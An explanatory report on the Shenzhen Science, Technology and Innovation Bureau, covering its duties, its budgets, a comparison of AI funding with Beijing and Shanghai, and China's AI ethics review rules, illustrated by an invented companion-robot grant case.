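# The Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau in China's AI governance

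## What is the Shenzhen bureau, and how does it answer to Guangdong and the national ministry?

The Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局, the Shenzhen bureau) is the department of the Shenzhen city government that plans science policy and funds research. Shenzhen is in Guangdong province, next to Hong Kong. It had about 17.6 million people in 2020 and is home to the telecoms and chip company Huawei, the drone maker DJI and the carmaker BYD. The bureau is one of several city bodies that deal with artificial intelligence. The chief one is the Shenzhen Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology (the industry bureau), which leads on AI as an industry. The Shenzhen bureau's direct superior is the city government, though two science departments also stand above it: the Guangdong provincial Department of Science and Technology (the Guangdong department) and the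 national Ministry of Science and Technology in Beijing (the science ministry).

### Duties, structure and name

Shenzhen Government Online's official English-language description of the bureau, *Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau of Shenzhen Municipality* (2024), lists eleven duties, none of which mentions AI. The bureau writes the city's science plans and drafts local laws on science. It designs the city's research programmes, distributes the grants and is responsible for how recipients use them. It promotes key laboratories at national, provincial and city level, and draws up the city's major research projects. It leads on technology transfer, the movement of results from laboratories to companies, and handles foreign experts' affairs, including their work permits. Its last duty is to carry out other tasks assigned by the city's Party committee, the city government and "other superior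 authorities".

The Shenzhen bureau (深圳市科技创新局) lists 13 divisions and three subordinate centres in its 2026 department budget. Some divisions handle administration (the general office, law and policy, personnel). Others correspond to the bureau's duties, with one each for basic research, research institutions, major projects, frontier technologies, technology transfer and foreign experts. No division has AI in its name. The major projects and frontier technologies divisions presumably handle most AI projects, though the budget does not assign those projects to any division.

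The centres do much of the daily work on grants. The Shenzhen Natural Science Foundation Committee organises the expert review of applications and manages basic research projects. The New Quality Productive Forces Science and Technology Promotion Centre follows the remaining projects through to final acceptance and registers technology contracts. "New quality productive forces" is the Party's current phrase for growth led by technology. The third centre studies policy and runs the Virtual University Park, which supports its member universities' activities in Shenzhen.

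The bureau's goals do include AI. For 2026 it promises to win "three battles" in computing: a Chinese-made supply of AI computing power, AI agents that run on devices, and an alliance around two open technologies, the OpenHarmony operating system and RISC-V chip designs. Its 2025 budget promised support for training large AI models and for computing based on Huawei's Ascend chips. These are research and engineering goals, and they give the bureau no authority over how companies deploy AI.

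Older sources call the bureau a commission. In 2023, the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Commission (深圳市科技创新委员会) published a notice inviting proposals for research topics from 17 April of that year. In the matching call of April 2024, the department called itself "our bureau", so the name changed at some point in those twelve months. The bureau's 2024 budget has the new name on its cover but still uses "commission" in several passages. It also describes the older organisation, with 14 divisions, four subordinate centres and responsibility for the city's high-tech zone, so the structure changed after the name did.

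### Who handles AI in the city

The clearest description of the city's AI work is in the *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), a city law from the Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress that has been in force since 1 November 2022. It makes the industry bureau the lead department (主管部门), the term in Chinese rules for the body chiefly responsible for a field. The industry bureau writes the AI industry plan and sends it to the city government for approval. It also publishes lists of tasks for which the city wants AI products, invites suppliers to offer solutions, and gives companies money to upgrade their equipment.

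The regulation makes the Shenzhen bureau responsible for planning basic research on AI, organising work on key technologies and helping to turn results into products. Under one article, the bureau may let several teams with very different technical approaches start on the same problem, assess them at intervals, and give further money according to results. Managing grants in this way is closer to the bureau's main work than regulating AI systems is.

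The market supervision department leads on standards for data in AI applications and, together with the industry bureau, on local AI standards. The regulation gives no new areas of work to the cyberspace administration (which oversees the internet), the health department, the police or a dozen others, which deal with AI "within the scope of their respective responsibilities". So a company that wants a research grant for a new model goes to the Shenzhen bureau, one that wants help to automate a factory goes to the industry bureau, and a hospital with a question about a diagnostic tool starts with the health authorities.

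The two bureaus' work on research and industry overlaps. The industry bureau (深圳市工业和信息化局) lists guiding technical progress and innovation in industry among its duties in its 2024 final accounts, while the science and technology bureau pays leading companies to develop products and components. The regulation leaves such overlaps to a coordination mechanism under the city government.

In October 2024 the city set up three new offices, one each for AI, new energy vehicles, and medicine and medical devices, according to *China's Shenzhen to prioritize AI, NEV, biomedical industries* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The city said it would staff them with young, capable officials and run them relatively independently of the existing government structure. The AI industry office promised to create more opportunities to use AI. Its purpose is promotion, which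 is closer to the industry bureau's work than to the Shenzhen bureau's, but the Xinhua report does not place it under either.

### What the province and the ministry can require

China's organic law on local government puts each city department under the unified leadership of its own city government. The department also receives "professional guidance or leadership" from the matching department one level up, as laws and regulations provide. Leadership includes the power to give orders, while guidance, the usual relation between science departments, means setting standards, explaining policy and checking results.

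The city controls the bureau's posts and money. The staffing office of the city's Party committee (中共深圳市委机构编制委员会办公室) drafts the plans for reorganising city government and reviews the duties, divisions and headcount of every department. In *深圳市科技研发资金管理办法* (2024), their rules for the research and development fund, the Shenzhen bureau and the city's finance bureau (深圳市科技创新局、深圳市财政局) make the Shenzhen bureau responsible for every stage of a grant, from the call for proposals to the recovery of misspent money. The finance bureau reviews the performance reports, and the city government approved the rules. The two bureaux cite documents from the State Council's general office and the Guangdong government as the basis for the rules, so higher levels of government shape the terms on which the city funds research, but they do not choose the projects.

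*广东省科技创新条例* (2024), Guangdong's regulation on science and technology innovation, makes the provincial department responsible for organising, coordinating and supervising science work across the province. City departments are responsible for this work within their own territory. The Standing Committee of the Guangdong Provincial People's Congress (广东省人民代表大会常务委员会) issued the regulation, which took effect on 1 October 2024 and applies throughout the province, including Shenzhen.

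Most of the regulation's requirements for cities are mild. Cities draw up their own science programmes based on national strategy and local needs. They may set up their own basic research funds, and the regulation encourages those with the means to spend more on basic research. Two provisions are firmer. A city's spending on science must grow at least as fast as its recurrent revenue. The city and the host institution must also, as circumstances allow, guarantee the basic operation of laboratories in the provincial system, while the Guangdong department decides how to classify and evaluate them. Shenzhen therefore helps maintain laboratories that the province evaluates. The regulation also makes the provincial government responsible for coordinating science ethics and city governments responsible for managing it locally.

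The Guangdong department (广东省科学技术厅) has the most control over its own programmes. Its 2024 rules for accepting finished provincial projects, *广东省省级科技计划项目验收管理办法*, reserve for it the power to set the procedure, order a second check, rule on terminated projects and make spot inspections, while city science departments assist. Provincial key laboratories work in a similar way. In its call for the 2025 round, the department refused applications from within the province that lacked a recommendation from the applicant's supervising department. A supervising department could therefore block a candidate by withholding its recommendation, but the Guangdong department made the selection after review.

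The relationship with the science ministry looks more like a bargain. The ministry and the Shenzhen city government (科技部、深圳市人民政府) jointly issued *中国特色社会主义先行示范区科技创新行动方案* (2020), an action plan for science in the city, which the Guangdong department did not sign. The ministry promised to support more state key laboratories and large national research facilities there, with AI first in the list of fields, and to let the city try out reforms with some tolerance for mistakes. The city promised to carry out the plan, with a timetable and named people responsible for each task. The two sides agreed to set up regular consultations, and the ministry would track progress, give guidance and evaluate the outcome. Nearly every commitment in the plan is to "support" or "encourage" something, and the plan contains no penalty for failure.

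The ministry can also design a pilot scheme and leave the city to work out how to implement it. *深圳综合改革试点创新举措和典型经验（第二批）*, an official list of measures from Shenzhen's reform pilot, describes a scheme that nine national departments, including the science ministry, drew up to give researchers ownership or long-term use of the results of their work. In November 2022, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange opened an exchange for technology and intellectual property, which helped put the scheme into effect by recording who held which rights.

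Two special statuses help explain why Shenzhen deals so directly with Beijing. It is one of five Chinese cities with separate planning status (计划单列), which gives it the economic management powers of a province and lets it settle its finances directly with the central government. In other respects it remains part of Guangdong, and provincial rules on laboratories and projects apply to it as they do to any other city. Shenzhen is also a special economic zone. Since 1992 its legislature has been able to pass zone regulations that adapt national and provincial rules to local needs, as long as they respect the basic principles of national law. Unlike the regulations of an ordinary Chinese city, these don't need the provincial legislature's approval. The 2022 AI regulation is a zone regulation. Because this power belongs to the city's legislature, the Shenzhen bureau can draft a regulation but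 cannot depart from ministry or provincial rules on its own authority.

### The 2023 reform and its local copies

In March 2023 the Party and the central government reorganised the top of this system. They created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that sets strategy and coordinates the ministries, and made the science ministry its working office. The ministry also lost much of its hands-on work. Policy for high-tech industry and high-tech zones went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry), agricultural science to the agriculture ministry, science for social development to several others, and the recruitment of foreign experts to the human resources ministry. The science ministry no longer reviews or manages individual research projects, but supervises the specialised agencies that do. Local governments had until the end of 2024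 to make their own changes.

In its rules on finished projects, the Guangdong department cites the reform plan the province adopted in 2024 as the reason for strengthening its coordination of provincial science programmes and its supervision of research money. The Shenzhen bureau's list of duties from December 2024 contains almost the same phrase about coordinating, evaluating and supervising research funds, so the wording appears to have been passed down from higher levels of government.

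In Shenzhen the change shows most clearly in the divisions and money the bureau lost. At the start of 2024 it had four divisions for high-tech companies and the high-tech zone. By the time of its 2024 final accounts, all four were gone and it had new divisions for frontier technologies, technology transfer and outside cooperation. It had also handed 330 million yuan to the industry bureau under the reform. 駐粵辦通訊 (2024), a newsletter from Hong Kong's trade office in Guangdong, reported on 26 August, in *深圳市工業和信息化局關於延長2024年第二批高新技術企業認定申報時間的通知*, that the industry bureau had extended the deadline for companies seeking recognition as high-tech enterprises. The industry bureau had therefore taken over this work by late summer. The split matches the national one, in which the industry ministry took over the work that the science ministry gave up.

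The match is only partial, though, because the science ministry gave up responsibility for foreign experts and for science for social development, while the Shenzhen bureau kept a division for each. A city department can evidently report to one ministry for most of its work and to another for the rest, rather than through a single line from bureau to provincial department to ministry.

The city's Party committee also has a science and innovation office (市委科创办). According to the bureau's 2026 budget, this office coordinates the writing of the city's science plan for 2026 to 2030, the bureau's most important planning document. At national level, the ministry also serves as the office of the Party commission. The Shenzhen bureau may well play the same role for its city, since it lists the office's work among its own goals, but the budget does not describe the arrangement.

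### Laboratories, projects, prizes and money

The bureau spends much of its money on national and provincial laboratories and projects. Slightly more than half of its 2026 budget is for laboratories and other research platforms, among them national laboratories, provincial laboratories, and state key laboratories that the province and the ministry build together. One of its goals for the year is to strengthen a group of provincial laboratories in AI and biotechnology. It also sets aside money for companies and institutes that take on major national projects. In 2024 it budgeted matching funds for national and Guangdong projects in the city, so a team that won a national or provincial grant could receive a second one from Shenzhen.

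As with laboratories, the bureau screens and nominates candidates for national and provincial science awards, and other bodies choose the winners. A Shenzhen scientist with the right connections can also be nominated without going through the bureau. In its call for the 2024 awards, the Guangdong department accepted nominations from provincial departments, provincial laboratories and senior academicians, as well as from city governments or the science departments they authorise.

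Funding is the only one of the bureau's links to higher levels of government that comes with a figure. The bureau's 2026 budget lists 59.55 million yuan from those levels, mainly from a central fund that supports local science. That is about 0.6% of its total budget of 10.008 billion yuan, and less than the 71 million yuan it plans to spend on the city's own science prizes.

The figure is uncertain because, near the end of the same document, the bureau reports that it has no budget for special transfers from above. That statement may be left over from a template, since the bureau printed the same sentence in 2024, or it may refer to a narrower accounting category. The bureau also gives the full 59.55 million as one reason why its 2026 budget is larger than its initial 2025 budget, which suggests that the earlier budget had no such item and that the share could easily be different in another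 year. The 2024 final accounts show zero subsidies from above, but under a heading that covers only non-fiscal payments to public institutions, so they do not settle the matter.

With those cautions, the share supports the conclusion that the bureau runs its programmes almost entirely on the city's money, and that neither the ministry nor the province could stop them by withholding this transfer. The share does not measure what the central government spends on research in Shenzhen, because national programmes pay many grants straight to the university, laboratory or company that wins them, and that money never enters the bureau's books. The bureau also leaves classified projects out of its published list. The share does not reflect the value of official titles either. Even if Shenzhen paid all of a laboratory's costs, the city would still need the Guangdong department to make the laboratory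 a provincial key laboratory.

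## How does Shenzhen's public funding for AI compare with that of Beijing and Shanghai?

The Shenzhen bureau does not publish a figure for its spending on AI, so a comparison with Beijing and Shanghai has to start from the whole budget of each city's science department. In 2026 the bureau's budget is about 70% larger than the comparable part of Shanghai's and close to Beijing's. These budgets exclude much of the money that the cities reserve for AI, which companies receive as vouchers, subsidies and investment, often from an industry department.

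### The Shenzhen bureau's budget since 2024

The bureau's initial department budget was about 13.74 billion yuan in 2024, 8.94 billion in 2025 and 10.01 billion (about $1.5 billion) in 2026. In its 2025 budget, the bureau attributes that year's 35% fall to zero-based budgeting, which requires a department to justify every item each year, and to a general instruction to economise. It adds that it now supports innovation in several ways, including industry funds and packages of loans, investment and subsidies. Some of the money may therefore have moved into funds outside the budget, but the bureau gives no amount.

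Comparing initial budgets exaggerates the fall. The bureau's 2024 final accounts show that it spent 11.81 billion yuan that year, well below its initial budget. During the year, the finance bureau took back 1.3 billion yuan to pay for government investment projects. Smaller sums went to the industry bureau, to district institutions carrying out research projects, and to Hetao, a research zone on the border with Hong Kong. The bureau's 2025 budget was 24% below its actual 2024 spending.

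More than half of the 2026 increase is for people rather than projects. In its 2026 budget, the bureau lists 612 million yuan from the city's talent budget, 416 million more for its research and development fund, and 60 million from higher levels of government. The fund, which pays for nearly all the bureau's grants, grew by less than 5%, from 8.68 billion to 9.10 billion yuan.

No line in the 2026 budget has AI in its name. The table's last column is inferred from the bureau's goals for the year and its descriptions of each line.

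| Line in the 2026 budget | Billion yuan | What it pays for | AI work that probably falls under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and platforms | 5.31 | National, provincial and city laboratories; sites for testing and pilot production | Provincial AI laboratories |
| Applied research | 2.84 | Technology projects led by companies; support for national projects in the city | Chinese-made AI computing; AI agents that run on devices |
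| Basic research | 0.67 | University and institute projects; joint programmes with Hong Kong and Macau | New methods and theory |
| Talent (two lines) | 0.76 | Recruiting teams, training young scientists, personal subsidies | AI researchers |
| Technology transfer | 0.14 | Technology contracts, start-up competitions | AI start-ups |
| Everything else | 0.30 | Prizes, salaries, running costs, the transfer from above | Little |

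The bureau lists its goals for AI computing and on-device agents under "key core technologies" for industry, so their funding most likely comes from the applied research line. That line also covers environmental technology, emergency safety, food, fashion and sport, so its total is a poor measure of AI funding. Laboratory funding is a poor measure too, because the bureau groups AI with biotechnology there and also pays for research in materials, energy and quantum science.

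Between 2024 and 2026, the balance of the bureau's funding shifted from individual research projects towards institutions. The bureau spent 1.56 billion yuan on its natural science foundation in 2024, then budgeted 1.07 billion for 2025 and 0.59 billion for 2026. Over the same period, its funding for laboratories rose from 4.51 billion to 4.72 billion and then 5.31 billion. The bureau rearranged its programmes in 2026, which may account for part of the change. Even so, AI researchers seeking money for a single basic project now compete for a much smaller sum than those whose laboratories have long-term support.

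### How a grant works

A grant begins with a public call for proposals. Institutions apply, experts review the applications, and the bureau decides which projects to fund. The winner signs a contract or task statement that sets the work and the budget. Under the research fund rules that took effect in January 2025, the bureau must make the payment due within 30 days of the signing. It may pay a grant of up to 1 million yuan all at once, but pays larger ones in instalments. The bureau withholds payment if the recipient has an overdue project, owes the city money from an earlier grant or has a frozen bank account. If the recipient does not fix the problem within a year, the bureau cancels or terminates the project.

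Companies normally have to put in some of their own money, while universities and research institutes do not. Recipients may spend the grant on computing hardware and software that the project needs, which matters for AI, but not on printers or general office computers. The bureau can also refund part of the cost of research after it is finished, or reward a result.

Projects end with acceptance, a check of their results against the contract. If a project passes, its institution can normally keep any unspent money for further research. If the bureau closes the project without a full pass, the institution must return the unspent money with interest. If the project fails, the institution must also return any money it spent improperly, but not what it spent within the rules. Recipients that withdraw or that obtained the grant by deception must repay all of it with interest.

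Article 21 of the 2022 Shenzhen AI regulation allows the bureau to fund rival teams in parallel, but sets no minimum for how much it must do so. Parallel funding makes sense when nobody can tell in advance which approach will work, although it means the city pays for some research that leads nowhere. In its 2026 budget, the bureau lists three ways of running technology projects: a leading company acts as the project's owner, a professional manager runs it, or the bureau posts a problem and invites teams to take it on. The list does not include parallel funding, which also has no budget line of its own.

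A 2025 policy from the bureau calls for leniency towards innovators whose publicly funded projects fail, which matters when several teams work on one problem, because most of them will lose. According to Zhang's *China's tech hub Shenzhen mandates leniency for innovators whose state-funded projects fail*, the policy covers universities, hospitals and companies. It applies if there was no misconduct or abuse of power and the innovators took reasonable steps to correct their errors. Acceptable reasons for failure include technical obstacles, a market that changed before the product was ready, and research that needed new methods and remained unfinished. Such failures should not count against the people or institutions in performance evaluations, or stop them from applying again.

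The policy mainly protects careers and future applications, since the fund rules already limit how much recipients must repay after an honest failure. It could help ambitious AI projects a good deal if the officials who assess later applications follow it.

### Comparing the three science departments

The raw totals for 2026 are 10.34 billion yuan for Beijing, 10.01 billion for Shenzhen and 7.58 billion for Shanghai, but they include different kinds of money. The total for Shanghai's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会) includes about 1.3 billion yuan that its institutions earn from services or receive from other sources. The total for Beijing's science commission (北京市科学技术委员会) includes 0.84 billion left over from earlier years and 0.61 billion in other income. The fiscal appropriation, which is the money the city's finance department allocates for the year, is a better measure. In Shenzhen it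 is almost identical to the total.

The departments also do different jobs. Shanghai's commission has 27 budget units, including the Shanghai Science and Technology Museum, and spends 0.38 billion yuan of its appropriation on museums and other science popularisation. Beijing keeps its natural history museum and planetarium under a separate body, the Beijing Academy of Science and Technology (北京市科学技术研究院), which has its own 1.56 billion yuan budget. The Shenzhen bureau's 2024 accounts record only 100,000 yuan for popularisation. A fair comparison therefore subtracts the 0.38 billion yuan from Shanghai's figure and leaves Beijing's and Shenzhen's unchanged.

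| 2026, billion yuan | Shenzhen | Shanghai | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | 10.01 | 7.58 | 10.34 |
| Fiscal appropriation | 10.01 | 6.26 | 8.89 |
| Appropriation without science popularisation | 10.01 | 5.88 | 8.89 |
| With the Zhongguancun committee added | – | – | 10.75 |

On the raw totals, Shenzhen is 32% ahead of Shanghai. After the adjustment it is 70% ahead.

Beijing's budget is harder to compare because its science commission shares an office with the Zhongguancun committee (中关村科技园区管理委员会), which runs the city's high-tech zone and publishes a separate budget with an appropriation of 1.86 billion yuan. Adding this to the commission's 8.89 billion gives 10.75 billion. The two budgets may overlap, since both list the same 19 subordinate units, but their separate totals, vehicles and running costs suggest that they don't. The Zhongguancun budget also includes 450 million yuan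 for helping companies grow and become recognised high-tech enterprises, and in Shenzhen the industry bureau has taken over that recognition. Beijing's comparable figure is therefore between 8.89 billion and 10.75 billion yuan. Shenzhen's falls within that range, so the evidence does not show that either city's science department outspends the other.

Beijing's commission is increasing funding for its natural science foundation in 2026, while Shenzhen has cut funding for its own. Both are giving more to institutions, including, in Beijing's case, "new-type" research institutes, which work more flexibly than traditional state ones.

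Shenzhen's 70% lead over Shanghai compares only two city departments, and the order could change if every district were included, since districts can be large funders. The science commission of Minhang (上海市闵行区科学技术委员会), a Shanghai district, has 1.70 billion yuan for 2026, more than a quarter of what the city commission receives. Three districts with budgets of that size would more than cover Shanghai's gap with Shenzhen. Shenzhen's districts also fund research, and Longgang's science bureau (深圳市龙岗区科技创新局) runs its own programmes with its own budget.

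Comparing only the science departments leaves out the industry departments, which is the larger omission for AI. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会) leads the city's work on AI, and its duties cover AI research as well as industry, computing power, training data and algorithms. In Shenzhen, the Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau is responsible for basic AI research and key technologies, so the comparison probably understates Shanghai's support for AI research.

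The appropriation for Shanghai's economy commission in 2026 is 6.42 billion yuan, up 38% from 2025. Only part of this is for AI, because the commission is also responsible for steel, ships, cars and energy supply, and runs four vocational schools. Most of the money, 5.06 billion yuan, is for "industrial development", with no separate figure for AI. Another 83 million yuan covers AI together with telecoms, software and the industrial internet, and 600 million yuan goes to bonuses for skilled staff in eight industries, including AI.

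Beijing divides responsibilities more like Shenzhen does. Its science commission organises research and helps companies with new technology, while the city's economy and information technology bureau handles industrial planning and helps products reach the market. The science commission is also responsible for finding places to try out new technology, which in Shenzhen is partly the AI industry office's job.

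### Vouchers and investment funds for AI

Shenzhen's best-defined support for AI is a set of vouchers for computing power, models and data, which the industry bureau announced on 18 December 2024. Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases ‘vouchers’ to support AI research and development* (2024) gives the terms.

Training vouchers help companies, universities and research institutes rent computing power for training large models. The city pays up to half of the contract, or 60% for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan per applicant. It can spend at most 500 million yuan a year on these vouchers, enough for 50 applicants at the maximum.

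The model vouchers are for companies that build applications on generative AI models registered with the national internet regulator. They cover up to 30% of the cost of buying the model, with a limit of 2 million yuan per company and a yearly ceiling of 100 million. Data vouchers, which support the sharing and trading of training data, have a yearly ceiling of 50 million. The three yearly ceilings add up to 650 million yuan, about 6% of the Shenzhen bureau's 2026 budget.

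The industry bureau announced the training vouchers, but the science bureau may pay for some of them. In its 2025 budget, the science bureau cites the city's training-voucher plan as one basis for a 2.02 billion yuan line for innovation and entrepreneurship. It does not say how much of that money was for vouchers. Its 2026 budget mentions only "science and technology innovation vouchers", a broader category that may include training vouchers.

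In February 2025, city officials promised larger sums. They planned a 10 billion yuan investment fund for AI and robotics and another 4.5 billion yuan of funding that year, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025). Xinhua linked the 4.5 billion to computing subsidies with the same 60% and 10 million yuan limits as the training vouchers. Vouchers can hardly account for all of that money, which is about seven times their combined yearly ceiling. It also equals half of the Shenzhen bureau's 2025 budget, so other departments or investors presumably had to contribute. Xinhua does not name a department behind the 10 billion yuan fund, but the bureau listed setting up funds for AI and robots among its goals for 2025.

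In May 2026, the director of Shanghai's economy commission promised an extra 1 billion yuan a year for five years to help AI companies, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026). Companies will be able to use computing power, data and models before paying for them. Shenzhen's vouchers cover the same three inputs but lower the final bill, whereas deferred payment mainly helps with cash flow. Shanghai will also draw on a 22.5 billion yuan municipal AI fund and coordinate with a 60 billion yuan national AI fund.

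| City | Scheme | Amount | Kind of figure | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Training vouchers | 500 million yuan a year | Ceiling | Industry bureau; also cited in the Shenzhen bureau's 2025 budget |
| Shenzhen | Model vouchers | 100 million yuan a year | Ceiling | Industry bureau |
| Shenzhen | Data vouchers | 50 million yuan a year | Ceiling | Industry bureau |
| Shenzhen | Further AI funding in 2025 | 4.5 billion yuan | One-year target | City officials |
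| Shenzhen | AI and robotics fund | 10 billion yuan | Planned fund size | City officials; similar goal in the Shenzhen bureau's 2025 budget |
| Shanghai | Extra support for AI companies | 1 billion yuan a year for five years | Planned yearly spending | Economy commission |
| Shanghai | Municipal AI fund | 22.5 billion yuan | Fund size | Announced by the economy commission |

Adding these amounts together would not give a total for either city. A fund buys stakes in companies over many years and is meant to recover its money, so 22.5 billion yuan in a fund is not comparable with 22.5 billion in grants. The national fund is not Shanghai's money, and companies elsewhere may compete for it. Shanghai's extra 1 billion a year is larger than Shenzhen's 650 million in voucher ceilings, but it comes on top of existing support, and a ceiling is the most Shenzhen could spend. Shanghai has a clearer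 lead in fund size, with more than twice Shenzhen's planned figure.

Beijing's two science budgets contain no comparable AI voucher or AI fund. This is weak evidence about the city's overall support for AI, because its economy and information technology bureau is responsible for supporting companies' growth and product sales.

None of the announcements records a payment to a company. The strongest evidence of money paid out is in the Shenzhen bureau's accounts for 2024, but the industry bureau announced the vouchers only two weeks before that year ended. The Shenzhen bureau reports that it used 99.99% of its research and development fund. It must have measured this against the reduced budget, since its total spending was about 14% below the original plan. The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which the bureau hired to evaluate the fund, rated it "excellent". The 99.99% rate shows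 that the bureau pays out nearly all the grant money that remains after budget reductions, but it does not show how much of that money went to AI.

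## Who checks the ethics of AI research in Shenzhen, and how do Beijing and Shanghai differ?

An AI project in Shenzhen is first reviewed by an ethics committee, which decides whether the work may start. The university, hospital or company doing the research has its own committee or uses another institution's. The Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau supervises this system for AI research and for every project it funds, and the city's industry bureau supervises it for the AI industry. A few riskier kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts, called expert re-review, which national rules assign to provinces and national ministries. Beijing and Shanghai follow the same rules, but they rank as provinces, so they can organise re-reviews themselves.

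### The 2023 national measures and Guangdong's plan

In 2023, the science ministry and nine other national bodies issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which took effect on 1 December. The measures cover research on people (including research that only uses their personal data), research on animals, and other work that could threaten health, public order or the environment. An institution working on AI must have an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" fields, which the measures do not define.

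Under the 2023 measures, an ethics committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. At least five must attend a meeting, and a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and it checks each approved project at least once a year.

Expert re-review applies to seven kinds of research, four of them in biology and medicine. The other three concern AI:

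- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer public thinking
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

After the institution's committee approves such a project, a panel of at least five experts checks whether the approval was lawful and reasonable. Members of the original committee may not sit on the panel, and two-thirds of the panel must agree.

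The measures assign re-review to "local" authorities, defined as provincial-level departments. The ministries sent the measures directly to cities with separate planning status, including Shenzhen, but the definition makes no exception for these cities. An ordinary Shenzhen company therefore goes to a Guangdong panel for re-review, while institutions under a national ministry can go to that ministry.

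Guangdong's government office has its own plan for carrying out the national policy. Shenzhen's later plan cites the provincial plan as a basis and places the city under the supervision of a provincial coordination mechanism for science ethics. Shenzhen also follows provincial rules on which grant applicants must sign an ethics pledge.

### The 2026 AI measures

In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of separate rules for AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The final version, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), is dated 20 March 2026, and ten departments released it in early April. It keeps the 2023 system of committees and re-review, and lists what reviewers should look for in an AI project: benefit to people, fairness, human control, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy.

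The new measures transfer some responsibility for AI ethics from the science ministry to the industry ministry. In 2023 the science ministry alone published the re-review list and interpreted the rules. The industry ministry now leads on AI ethics, draws up the AI re-review list with the science ministry, and interprets the AI measures. The science ministry still guides ethics supervision across all the sciences and runs the national register of committees. The draft measures already divided the work this way, in line with the 2023 reform of the ministries.

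The final text requires local authorities to supervise AI ethics review in their area, organise re-reviews within 30 days and keep a channel open for reports of violations. They may also write local rules and set up service centres, which review projects for institutions without a suitable committee. A centre may also carry out re-reviews, but not of projects it has already reviewed, a safeguard missing from the draft.

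"Local" again means a provincial department, here one that the provincial government chooses for AI. The measures give cities no duties. If Guangdong chose its industry department, the city's science bureau would handle everyday supervision of a Shenzhen laboratory, and the province's industry department would handle re-review.

A national pilot scheme gives cities a more direct role in AI ethics review. It runs from 1 June to 30 November 2026, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Each participating province nominates one or two cities and carries out at least three expert re-reviews. Xinhua reported in *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) that the scheme covers provinces with a national pilot zone for AI innovation and application. Guangdong probably qualifies, because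 *宝安区关于打造人工智能创新应用集聚区的行动方案（2025—2026 年）* (2025), a plan by the government of Shenzhen's Bao'an district, describes Shenzhen as building such a zone. The province could still nominate cities other than Shenzhen.

### The 2024 Shenzhen ethics plan

Shenzhen's own rules date from 9 November 2024, when the city government's general office issued *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024). The plan sets up a citywide coordination mechanism, with an expert committee to advise it. The Shenzhen bureau houses the mechanism's office and handles its daily work. Other departments keep responsibility for their own fields, on the principle that whoever is in charge of a field supervises it.

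The Shenzhen bureau leads on city-funded science projects and on AI research, whoever pays for it. The industry bureau leads on AI-related industries, the education bureau on schools and universities, the health commission on medical research in hospitals and clinics, and the city's finance regulator on financial technology. These fields overlap, so an AI project at a university, for example, falls under both the education bureau and the Shenzhen bureau. The plan has no rule for choosing between them.

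Institutions whose AI research involves sensitive content must set up an ethics committee, enter it in the national register and give it what it needs to work independently. After approval, the institutions must still watch for new risks and deal with violations by their own staff. Joint projects with Hong Kong or Macau need ethics review under the rules of each place involved.

The Shenzhen bureau has the most control over research it funds. It must consider ethics at every stage of a city project, from the call for proposals to final acceptance. In AI, medicine and other sensitive fields, the project leader and the institution sign an ethics pledge before the bureau approves the grant. Under a "one-vote veto" (一票否决), an ethics violation disqualifies applicants from city projects, science awards and honorary titles, regardless of scientific merit. The plan does not specify how serious a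 violation must be or how long the veto lasts.

If someone breaks the rules in a city science project, the Shenzhen bureau investigates. For other publicly funded research, the department that manages the money investigates. If the research has no public funding, the institution investigates its own staff first. When the suspect is the institution itself or its head, under the 2023 measures the case goes to the body above it or, if there is none, to the provincial science department. For a private company in Shenzhen, this is the Guangdong department.

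The responsible departments, funders and employers can order corrections, stop the research, recover grants, withdraw awards, bar people from their profession and temporarily exclude them from public funding. The 2026 measures add no penalties of their own, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). They refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and science. A company that does not need public money therefore faces more risk from data protection law than from the Shenzhen bureau.

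### An invented example: a companion robot

Suppose a small private company wants a city grant to build a companion robot for old people who live alone. The robot will estimate its owner's mood from their face and voice, and adjust what it says to match. To train it, the company plans to record 60 volunteers at home.

When the company applies for the grant, the Shenzhen bureau checks whether the veto applies. The company and its project leader sign the pledge before the bureau approves the grant. The company also needs approval from an ethics committee before it records anyone. If it cannot find seven suitable members, it can entrust the review to another institution's committee or to a service centre. The reviewers ask whether the volunteers understand what they are agreeing to, how the company will protect the recordings, and whether an owner can overrule the robot or switch it off.

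Under the 2023 measures, the institution's committee next decides whether the robot needs expert re-review. The robot will certainly affect its owner's emotions, but it may not count as a system that merges people with machines. If the committee decides that re-review is needed, the company applies to the responsible provincial department, and the committee later checks the project every six months instead of every twelve. Otherwise, the project goes ahead without any outside panel. The company may also be able to skip re-review if the robot's software is already subject to national registration or approval rules for generative AI that include ethics.

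The Shenzhen bureau supervises the project while it is running. If the team records visitors who never agreed to take part, the bureau investigates and can demand the grant back. It checks the ethics again when the company submits its results for acceptance at the end of the project.

Once the company starts making and selling the robot, the industry bureau takes the lead, because the work is now part of the AI industry. The plan sets no date or event for this handover. The 2022 Shenzhen AI regulation also requires the company to assess possible harm to users. If the company uses customers' conversations to develop a new model, that work is both research and industry, so both bureaus have a claim to supervise it. The Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau remains responsible for the original grant, so it would handle the case if a volunteer complained a year after the launch that the consent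 form was forged.

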